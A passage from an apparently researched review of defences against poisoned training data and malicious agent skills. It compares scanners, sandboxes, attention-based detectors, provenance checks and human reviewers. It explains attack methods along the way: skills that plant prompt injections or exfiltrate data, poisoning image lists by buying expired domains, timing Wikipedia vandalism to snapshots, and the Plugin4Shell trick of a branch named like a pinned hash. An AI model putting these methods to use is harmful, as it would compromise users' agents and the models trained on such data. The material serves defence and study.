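Most of the detectors were better at finding harmful code than harmful instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of attacks in instructions. Cisco's scanner caught 96.5% of code attacks and 83.1% of instruction attacks with a language model, but 46.9% and 18.7% with fixed rules alone. AI-Infra-Guard and the language model version of Cisco's scanner each caught only about a third of the skills that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers. Legitimate skills also contain instructions about what role an agent should play and how it should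 answer, so a detector has to judge whether those instructions serve the skill's advertised purpose.

Sentry's scanner was the exception. It caught 97.6% of attacks in instructions and more than 91% of attacks of every type, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the clean skills. The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection.

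### Why honest skills set off alarms

Scanners that use fixed rules have trouble detecting attacks that use ordinary commands. A command that deletes a folder, for example, looks the same in an attack as in a clean-up script. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, planted attacks in ordinary skills and scored the resulting skills with five kinds of automated analysis that did not run the code. The analysis caught 93% of 28 skills that sent data to an attacker and 42% of 12 prompt injections, but none of 11 skills that destroyed the user's files.

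Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 published skills. The program flagged 1.75% of them, and the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office documents include a script that loads compiled code into another program. Trail of Bits, which found the example, finds it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. The script's stated purpose is to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Cisco's scanner rated the finding as low risk based on that explanation, although one of its fixed rules rated it as medium. Rejecting such explanations would block honest skills, but relying on them means trusting the skill's author.

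Static scanners, which inspect files without running them, can also be evaded. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past every scanner it tried, and it advises organisations to choose skills for their staff instead of relying on a scanner.

A static scanner can still do better by tracing how the text and the code work together. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate a skill's instructions into simple program steps, such as "read this file" or "send this data". Their program joined these steps to the skill's scripts and followed the data through both. This helps with attacks split between instructions and scripts, such as the copied PowerPoint skill with the harmful backup script.

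On 117 malicious and 117 clean skills, the program had an average recall of 95.2% and a precision of 80.2%, so it wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean skills, a rate similar to that of Sentry's scanner. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to 66,157 skills from ClawHub. After further tests and a manual audit, they confirmed 627 (0.95%) as malicious.

### Following stolen data in a sandbox

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that tracks data while an agent uses a skill. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one holding a password, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents. It then follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text, and reports a leak if the marker reaches an unapproved network address. It also reports changes to files that the skill has no reason to change.

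Tracking the data reduces false alarms because clean skills also open sensitive files. With tracking switched off, the sandbox caught about as many attacks but flagged 16% of clean skills, up from 2%.

Ji and colleagues tested 150 malicious and 50 clean skills, each in its original form and in two disguised versions. The sandbox detected 96.7% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. Another form of disguise lowered the average detection rate to 94.8%. They also ran 622 of the published skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, leaving out those that would not work on a single Linux machine. The sandbox detected 87.3% of these across the original and disguised versions.

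The sandbox's 2% false positive rate may be too optimistic, since it represents three mistakes in 150 tests on clean skills that were probably easy to classify. Cisco's scanner also flagged only 2% of those skills in their original form, but it flagged 9.6% of Guo and colleagues' popular skills when using fixed rules and 36.6% when using a language model. Ji and colleagues did not test their sandbox on the popular skills.

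When the sandbox missed a published attack, it was usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it, which left nothing to record. A person reading the file could still have found that instruction. In other cases, the attacker's server had gone offline or the skill needed an account that the sandbox did not have. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the published skills in their original form, compared with 87.6% for the sandbox. Running a skill is therefore most useful when its author has disguised the attack.

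Each sandbox test took 153 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. One sandbox would take almost six months to test a collection as large as Liu and colleagues', though a registry could run many sandboxes at once.

### Attention as a guide to suspicious passages

A language model uses numerical weights, called attention, to determine how much each piece of text affects how it processes the rest. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) argues that a planted instruction can work only if the model attends to it.

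A detector can't identify an attack from the model's attention alone, because a skill consists largely of instructions and the model attends to the legitimate ones too. In Guo and colleagues' test, Attention Tracker, an older detector designed to find instructions hidden in ordinary data, flagged every malicious skill but also all 4,000 clean ones.

Etteib and colleagues therefore used attention only to decide which passages to examine. Their program splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs and blocks of code, and has a small model read the whole skill. It scores each word fragment by the average attention the fragment receives in the model's last four layers, then adds up the scores in each passage. A larger model judges the five highest-scoring passages, and the program flags the skill if any of them looks malicious enough.

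In a laboratory test with 21 malicious and 120 clean skills, the planted passage was among the top five in 86% of the malicious skills, but the larger model often failed to recognise it. The program flagged only 52% of the malicious skills and none of the clean ones.

The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Scanning with the larger model cost about $34. For comparison, they had the same model read every skill in full, which cost about $76. Two of the researchers read 359 of the skills that one or both methods had flagged.

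| Reviewers' verdict | Skills |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious | 131 |
| Tool for attacking or testing systems, not aimed at its user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, based only on the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. If the 80 security tools are counted as not malicious, between 36% and 70% of all 359 skills were malicious, depending on how many of the disputed cases were malicious.

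Among 82 skills with an attack hidden behind a useful function, the program that judged selected passages found 68, while a full reading of each skill found 37. The true recall of both methods is unknown because nobody read the skills that both had passed.

### What false alarms cost

Some screening programs pass their doubtful cases to a person. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to read a SKILL.md file and score how strongly the file supports the statement that the skill is malicious. The registry picks a threshold and sends skills that score above it to a human reviewer. It can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but its reviewers then have more to read.

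At the standard threshold, SkillScreen caught 95.6% of malicious skills of kinds it had not seen in training, and flagged 3.3% of clean ones. At 99% recall, it flagged 22.6% of clean skills. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 flagged at least 87% at the same recall, because they gave only a few dozen different scores.

The next table applies these rates and some of the earlier ones to an invented registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. The rates come from different test collections, so small differences between the rows mean little.

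| Check | Malicious skills caught | Clean skills flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillScreen, standard threshold | 96 | 327 | 23% |
| SkillScreen, set for 99% recall | 99 | 2,237 | 4% |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 98 | 2,319 | 4% |
| Ji and colleagues' sandbox | 87 | 198 | 31% |

With the lower threshold, SkillScreen catches three more malicious skills and flags about 1,900 more clean ones. That could be worthwhile if one missed skill would expose thousands of users, but only if the registry has the staff to review every flagged skill. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 24 of every 25 skills may become less careful.

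Malicious skills made up an even smaller share of Liu and colleagues' collection. At the 21% false positive rate that Huang and colleagues use in their own precision estimates, SkillScreen would have sent reviewers about 20,800 of the skills in that collection, not 762. A registry could shorten that list by first running the flagged skills in a sandbox, but it might then miss malicious skills whose attacks did not run during the test.

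SkillScreen raised many more false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources, flagging 56% to 64% of the clean ones at thresholds chosen in advance for 99% recall. One of those sources used a template in which the clean and malicious versions differed only in their commands, such as checking disk space or deleting files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 clean versions and GPT-5.5 flagged none, which suggests that GPT-5.5's verdicts depended on what the commands do.

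### How much the human reviewers prove

Liu and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about only nine skills, while Etteib and colleagues' two reviewers were left with disputes about 121 of 359. Both pairs were experienced, but Liu and colleagues' reviewers had logs of what each skill did, while the other pair had only the skill's files. The logs probably explain part of the difference. Etteib and colleagues' reviewers also had to choose among four verdicts instead of two, including one for security tools that are hard to classify.

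Guo and colleagues' reviewers also had logs. Two researchers checked the labels on a sample of 300 model-written skills and agreed that every one was malicious. But an automated test had already found malicious behaviour in those skills, and the sample contained no clean skills that the reviewers could have wrongly labelled malicious.

Agreement between reviewers does not show that their verdicts are accurate. Liu and colleagues used the reviewers' verdicts to determine which skills counted as malicious, so their study could not reveal an attack that both reviewers had wrongly cleared. To measure a reviewer's false negative rate, researchers would have to mix known attacks with clean skills, as Zeng and colleagues did with poisoned images.

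The reviewers in all three studies were also security researchers who knew they were looking for attacks, so their results are weak evidence of how well ordinary users or developers would judge a skill before installing it. Those people could read the listing and the files, but they wouldn't have the network recordings that settled the nine disputes.

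## What provenance checks prove and what they leave open

Scanners, sandboxes and reviewers look for harm in what a dataset or skill contains or does. Provenance checks establish where an item came from, who approved it and whether it has changed since. They do not assess whether its content is harmful, so a poisoned photograph of a dog will pass if it is unchanged since its maker published it.

### Hashes, signatures, build records and data records

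A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which for the widely used SHA-256 is always 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The publisher computes the hash and gives it to the recipient separately from the file. The recipient hashes the file that arrives and rejects it if the two strings differ. A match shows that the recipient has exactly the bytes the publisher hashed, including any poison already in them. The attacker must also be unable to change the published hash, because someone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

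A digital signature can also link a file to a person or organisation. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed these exact bytes, but not that they read the file or that the key wasn't stolen. The recipient also needs a reliable way to connect the key to a name. A signature covers only what was signed, so the valid signature on the Windows updater in the copied coding skills did not cover the malicious component beside it.

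A build record links a compiled program to the readable source code it was made from. The service that compiles the program records which version of the source it used, what steps it ran and the hash of the result, then signs the record. This matters because people review source code, but computers often run a compiled version. Trail of Bits made a test skill with a harmless script and a precompiled copy of that script that did something extra. A user who required a build record for every compiled file would have rejected the skill. But if the harmful lines are in the source, a program can have an accurate build record and still be harmful. A build record also adds little for SKILL.md, which held most of the harmful elements that Liu and colleagues found, because the agent reads that file as written.

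A data record describes where a training example came from, who collected it, when, and how they changed it. It is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, although a signature shows who that was. The record also needs enough detail. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted comments, an accurate record of each page's address and date would have identified the website but not the stranger who wrote the comment.

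### Lists of addresses that outlive their owners

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. This avoids the storage costs and copyright problems of distributing the images, but a website may have a new owner by the time someone uses the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated what it would cost to exploit this. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, and counted the images on domains that had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The next table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

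| Dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |

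Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests and answered each one with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test what such an attack could do, they swapped 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M, left the captions alone and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, they got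 a safety filter to classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Reviewers of the original images could not have prevented this attack, because those images were not poisoned. Later reviewers may not notice anything odd either, since the new owner of a domain could serve clean-label poisoned images that still match their captions.

### What hashes stop and what they throw away

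If the publisher records the SHA-256 hash of each picture when adding it to the list, the swap fails. The downloader computes the hash of the picture it receives and discards the picture if that hash differs from the recorded one. This works however well the attacker has disguised the poison, because the check does not depend on noticing anything in the picture.

A hash check also discards many clean images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the dataset's URLs still led to an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. The researchers looked for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found only one, whose new owner served advertisements. If used to detect poison, the hash check would have rejected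 1.8 million images, all or nearly all of them clean, for a false positive rate of about 62%.

A perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture is resized or slightly altered, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can make a poisoned picture with nearly the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a meaningful defence.

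Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the publisher made the list. If an attacker uploads a poisoned clean-label image and waits for a scraper to collect it, as Shafahi and colleagues imagined in 2018, the publisher records its correct hash. The check then ensures that every user receives that image. Carlini and colleagues state that their defence assumes an honest publisher and a clean list.

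Dataset publishers had only partly adopted hashes when the researchers revised their paper for publication in 2024. After the researchers contacted them, publishers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the downloads they logged. But three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

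A published hash is also useless if it covers the wrong data or nobody checks it. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of each image's web address and caption but not of the image itself. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of celebrity faces, did have image hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

### True records of vandalised pages

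Carlini and colleagues' other attack shows that a data record can be accurate even when the data it describes is poisoned. People who train models on Wikipedia use official snapshots, not the live site. English Wikipedia's snapshots were made on the 1st and 20th of each month, in order of article number, so an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. The attacker could vandalise the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the change permanently even if an editor reversed it an hour later.

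The researchers made no edits. They combined their predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reverse changes, and estimated that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so the real share would be lower. The median for about 35 other languages was 8.2%.

A hash of that snapshot would match, and a record of the site and date would be correct. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, 90% of vandalism would be reversed before release, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait. That gain comes from human review, and the provenance record only identifies the version that editors need to correct. Carlini and colleagues warn that the gain would not extend to changes that look valid to a person and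 affect only a model.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning applies the same idea to software for agents. A plugin is an add-on that can bundle skills with other tools, and a plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where to fetch plugins. A catalogue entry can include a 40-character hash that identifies one exact version of the plugin's code. Someone reviews that version, the marketplace pins it, and agents are supposed to install only that version, even if the publisher later changes the plugin. Pinning is the obvious defence against skills like the ones Zenity found, which were harmless until their publishers changed them.

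On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four leading coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Git, the system that stores the code, lets people name branches, or lines of development, and a branch name could look exactly like the pinned hash. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore give that name to a branch containing different code, and the agent would fetch that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that involved a different name.

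The agents used the hash to find the code but didn't check the fetched code against it, so the attacker did not have to break the hash function or compromise the marketplace. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix in which the agent identifies the version it actually fetched and stops unless it matches the pin. FaceScrub's users had much the same problem because the download scripts ignored good hashes.

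Even a careful user could not have avoided the attack, because the plugin could have been harmless when reviewed, come from a trusted marketplace and been correctly pinned. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without any action by the user.

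The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as a dishonest author, through a stolen account, or by taking over a project that changed hands. AIR also mentions in passing that GitHub rejects names that look like hashes, so for every agent except Gemini CLI, the trick would have required a plugin hosted elsewhere. AIR, which sells plugin security and reports that its own customers were safe, put "millions of agents affected" in its headline. That number probably reflects how many people use these agents, and fewer must have had an exposed plugin.

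AIR told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fixed in version | Public trace of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June, with release notes that do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | None found |
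| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

As of 18 September, none of the companies had published a security advisory. Claude Code users who relied on the release notes would have had no reason to update quickly. GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes to the repository.

Many plug-ins may have no pinned version to enforce. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that plug-in updates in Claude Code had no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalled a plug-in got whatever its publisher had posted most recently. This seems to contradict AIR's account of marketplaces that pin reviewed versions, probably because pinning is optional and Red Hat was describing plug-ins whose catalogue entries omit it.

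### Excluding a source without finding the poison

Provenance is most useful where inspection misses nearly all of the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge model that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Suppose a developer combines 20 datasets of 5,000 answers each and then learns that one supplier was dishonest. If the developer can tell which answers came from that supplier, deleting those 5,000 removes all of the supplier's poison without anyone having to identify it. Without that record, a judge with the same detection rate would find at most about 290 of the 5,000.

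A provenance record has to contain the right facts. In *Phantom Transfer*, the bias came from hidden instructions given to the teacher model, so a record that named only the model would have been accurate but falsely reassuring. The developer would also need to know who ran the model and, ideally, with what instructions. A dishonest supplier would leave the instructions out, so the supplier's name is more useful than its description of its methods.

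The provenance record also has to follow the data as other developers reuse it. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced chains of reuse as long as eight steps. A developer who knows only the last supplier will not know that the data came from a poisoned dataset several steps back. If models have already trained on the data, the developer can at least use the record to identify which ones to retrain.

Developers need a reason to distrust a source before they exclude it, and they often find one only after something has gone wrong. Excluding a source also removes its clean data. If 250 poisoned documents came from a website that supplied a million, dropping the site would also remove 999,750 clean documents. The loss is much easier to accept when one supplier wrote an entire fine-tuning dataset, which is also when *Phantom Transfer* works best.

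A skill's publisher account can be used in the same way, because one account often publishes many malicious skills, as in the ClawHub campaign. Once a registry has confirmed that a few of an account's skills are malicious, it can remove the rest without finding the harmful part of each one. But attackers can easily open new accounts, so this works much better for cleaning up after a campaign than for stopping the next one.

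### Popularity is a different kind of evidence

Stars and download counts don't establish any of the facts that a hash or signature does, though they often appear next to a skill's name and owner and are easy to mistake for part of its history. They may not even refer to the skill. For example, brand-landingpage gained stars by joining a popular repository.

A repository also keeps its star count when a stranger takes it over, so users can't detect the change of control from the stars. Requiring the old owner's signature gives them a chance to notice, because the new owner can't sign changes with the old owner's key unless they obtained it too.

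### Adoption and official advice

Ordinary software registries have gone furthest. The main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, npm and PyPI, can display signed records of how a package was built. They also support trusted publishing, which lets the registry accept releases directly from a named project's automated build process, so there is no long-lived password to steal. *What's new in git-pkgs* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a tool that can report both kinds of information for every package a project uses, and that also covers the Ruby registry. SLSA, the common standard for build records, grades them by how hard they are to forge. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the level above that requires the service to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

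The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of its tool for signing AI models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a replaced file. A model trained on poisoned data would still get a valid signature, because the tool doesn't check how the files were made. Users can still trace a signed model to whoever released it.

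Skills have weaker protection because the public Agent Skills format does not require a signature. Trail of Bits recommends that companies know where each skill comes from, pin its version and control who can add or update it, as careful companies already do with other software. Digital Matters gives similar advice for plugins and adds that organisations should know which repositories their pins point to. After Plugin4Shell, they also need to confirm that their agent checks the pin.

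The most direct advice on training data comes from joint guidance on AI data security that the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from, use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and sign trusted revisions. To counter the expired-domain attack, it recommends that people who compile lists of web data attach a hash to each item. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer could follow all of it and still use a dataset that was poisoned before it was first hashed.

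## When human reviewers catch flaws made to look legitimate

Provenance checks confirm where a file came from, but somebody still has to judge its contents. The best reason to have a person do this is that people know things the file does not contain. A reviewer can ask whether a skill's purpose requires a password, and can notice oddities that no rule covers. Liu and colleagues' two reviewers used this kind of judgement to clear hundreds of skills that automated checks had flagged.

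Many researchers also think human reviewers catch things that AI misses. AAAI-26, an AI conference, gave authors and reviewers an AI-written review of each paper alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The survey measured impressions rather than counting errors, and respondents also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones.

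Reviewers can also no longer treat competent documentation as a sign that a skill was made carefully, because an attacker can use AI to produce it in minutes. Kostakos (2026) makes a similar point about academic review in *Ignore the Writing*, arguing that reviewers treated clear and detailed prose as a sign of careful work and that AI has now made such prose effortless to produce.

Open-source software has a long public record of people reviewing work from strangers. In one famous case, someone made a discovery by paying attention, although they were not reviewing anything at the time.

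### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool found on most Linux systems. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches for several projects. Meanwhile, messages on the xz mailing list put the lead maintainer under sustained pressure, and by January 2024 Jia Tan controlled the project's website. In February, Jia Tan added a backdoor in the older sense of the word, hidden code that could let an attacker into other people's computers.

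Freund (2024) described how he found the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz, up from 0.3 seconds. Freund first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the xz project itself.

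Most of the harmful code was in two compressed files presented as test data. The part that activated it was only in the packages that people download, not in the public repository where developers follow changes. The two files were in the repository, though, and Freund pointed out that no test in the first affected release used them. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) therefore went slightly too far in concluding that looking at the repository revealed nothing amiss.

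That release came out in late February, and a second followed on 9 March. Freund published his report on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted either one. By then the backdoor had been in public releases for about a month, and nobody who reviewed xz had reported it. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) says "a stroke of luck" aided the discovery. If the backdoor had been half a second faster, Freund would have had much less reason to investigate. Still, Freund, who was not a security researcher, connected a slow login with a compression tool, which a fixed rule would probably not have done.

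### Flawed patches sent to Linux

In 2020, Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested reviewers by sending flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls these patches "hypocrite commits". Each one appeared to fix a small, real problem but also added the missing conditions for a more serious flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

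The researchers prepared three such patches, each changing fewer than five lines, and emailed them from an anonymous account. Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then ask the maintainer not to use it and supply a correct fix. They report that no flawed patch entered any version of Linux.

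The paper presents the experiment as proof that the attack is practical, but later accounts give less support to that conclusion. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and says that none got past review. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a news report that maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because they had noticed the flaw. Three patches are also too few for meaningful statistics, as the software researcher Jones points out.

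The same paper contains better evidence about reviewers, from accidental flaws. Wu and Lu compared memory flaws that had entered Linux between 2015 and 2020 with similar flaws that maintainers had blocked during review. When a patch involved parts of the program that run at the same time, maintainers had caught only about 19% of the flaws. The true rate is probably lower, because the count omits flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Of the 138 flaws from small patches that Wu and Lu studied, they attributed 9.4% to carelessness and most of the rest to the complexity of the code.

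The experiment caused a long dispute because the maintainers had not agreed to take part. Wu and Lu applied to their university's ethics board only afterwards, and the board decided that the study was not research on human subjects. They apologised for wasting maintainers' time but at first defended the work as a study of a process rather than individuals. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, later explained that the team had not asked permission because the maintainers would have been looking for the patches. Two days after that letter, the researchers withdrew the paper and accepted that they should have obtained consent.

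By then a senior maintainer had announced a ban on contributions from the university, prompted by a later batch of poor patches that turned out to have been submitted in good faith. Eighty-five developers helped recheck the university's earlier work. Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued over how serious the breach was. One compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Others replied that a company authorises those tests, and that deceiving volunteers and taking up their time without consent does real harm. The comparison suggests a better design, in which a project's leaders approve the test but individual reviewers don't know when it will happen.

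### Telling reviewers what to look for

Lu was probably right that a warning would have changed the result. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common and easily detected security flaw. Many more found it when the researchers told them the code contained one.

Nobody can give real reviewers that hint, so Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a more realistic instruction. They asked 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the flaws. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to that change and its flaws.

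If the eightfold figure refers to probability, as the paper says, at most one reviewer in eight could have found the flaws without the instruction. If it refers to odds, which studies of this kind often report, a rise from 20% to 67% would also fit. Either way, many developers who could find the flaws had not been looking for them. The same may be true of the maintainers who accepted brand-landingpage.

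### Why people miss rare targets

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and X-rayed bags. They cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when the researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. In a baggage experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

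The combined results show no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless items, but people do change how much evidence they demand before they report a target. An invented example shows how large the effect of that change can be. Suppose a reviewer gives every skill a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for clean skills and around 2.5 for malicious ones, both with a standard deviation of 1.

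| Reviewer flags scores above | Malicious skills missed | Clean skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% |
| 2.11 | 35% | 1.7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. After a long run of clean skills, moving to the higher threshold feels reasonable because it avoids many false alarms, but it lets through more than three times as many attacks.

Experience does not seem to help. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. They found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they were right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Security reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests the published average is somewhat too high.

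Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that wandering attention caused most of the misses.

These experiments used pictures, so the effect may not carry over to reading code. If it does, registries have another reason to run automated checks first. In Liu and colleagues' study, confirmed attacks made up 0.16% of the whole collection but 20.6% of the skills that automated checks sent to the two reviewers. That higher share may have kept the reviewers more willing to call a skill malicious.

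### More to review and more approvals

AI tools have made code much faster to write, but people still have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

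| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This pattern fits approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without much thought when there are too many, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting. Users of AI agents are similarly tempted when an agent repeatedly asks permission to run commands. After approving forty harmless requests in a day, they are unlikely to study the next one closely.

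Code quality did not visibly suffer at the company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code, which received about 9% more human comments than other code and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

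This is reasonable evidence that less human review did not cause a sudden rise in ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about planted flaws, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. A company that had installed the altered xz in early March 2024, for example, would have had no reason to remove it until Freund's report. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss many defects.

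### A condition for catching a flaw

The flaws that people caught conflicted with something they could check, such as a label, a description or the normal speed of a login. Reviewers also had to make the comparison, which they are less likely to do when they don't expect to find a flaw or have a heavy workload.

| Case | What a reviewer could compare | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures with false labels | Label and content | The 48 inspectors caught about nine in ten |
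| Clean-label pictures | Nothing useful | They caught under 14% |
| Skills with sandbox logs | Description and behaviour | Liu and colleagues' reviewers settled every case |
| The false web address | Named owner and real owner | Maintainers accepted the skill |
| xz | Release package and repository | Nobody reported the difference until logins slowed down |

The Linux patches only seem to break this condition, because review can stop a flaw without detecting it. Maintainers didn't always see the flaw in the patches they turned down, since they can reject a patch for being unnecessary or badly made. Making contributors show that a change is needed is still useful protection, but an attacker can get past it by offering something people want, as Jia Tan did for two years.

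The students who judged altered pictures with nothing to compare them with are a harder case, because they still did much better than chance. They knew what photographs normally look like, though, and many of the alterations were visible patches or noise. The condition therefore has to count ordinary knowledge as something to check against. That makes it looser, and we risk explaining every success afterwards by finding some conflict that the reviewer must have noticed.

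The condition is useful only if it predicts results in advance. It predicts that people will do better when they have an original to compare, as the students did with filtered photos, and that reviewers will fail on *Phantom Transfer*'s short, correct answers however long they look. Nobody has formally tested the second prediction with people. The condition would be wrong if reviewers could reliably pick out those answers without the clean dataset or any record of their source.

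### Review practices and the evidence for them

The easiest change is to ask reviewers explicitly to look for security problems, which the experiment by Braz and colleagues directly supports. But the experiment measured only one review session, and the instruction may lose its effect when people see it every day.

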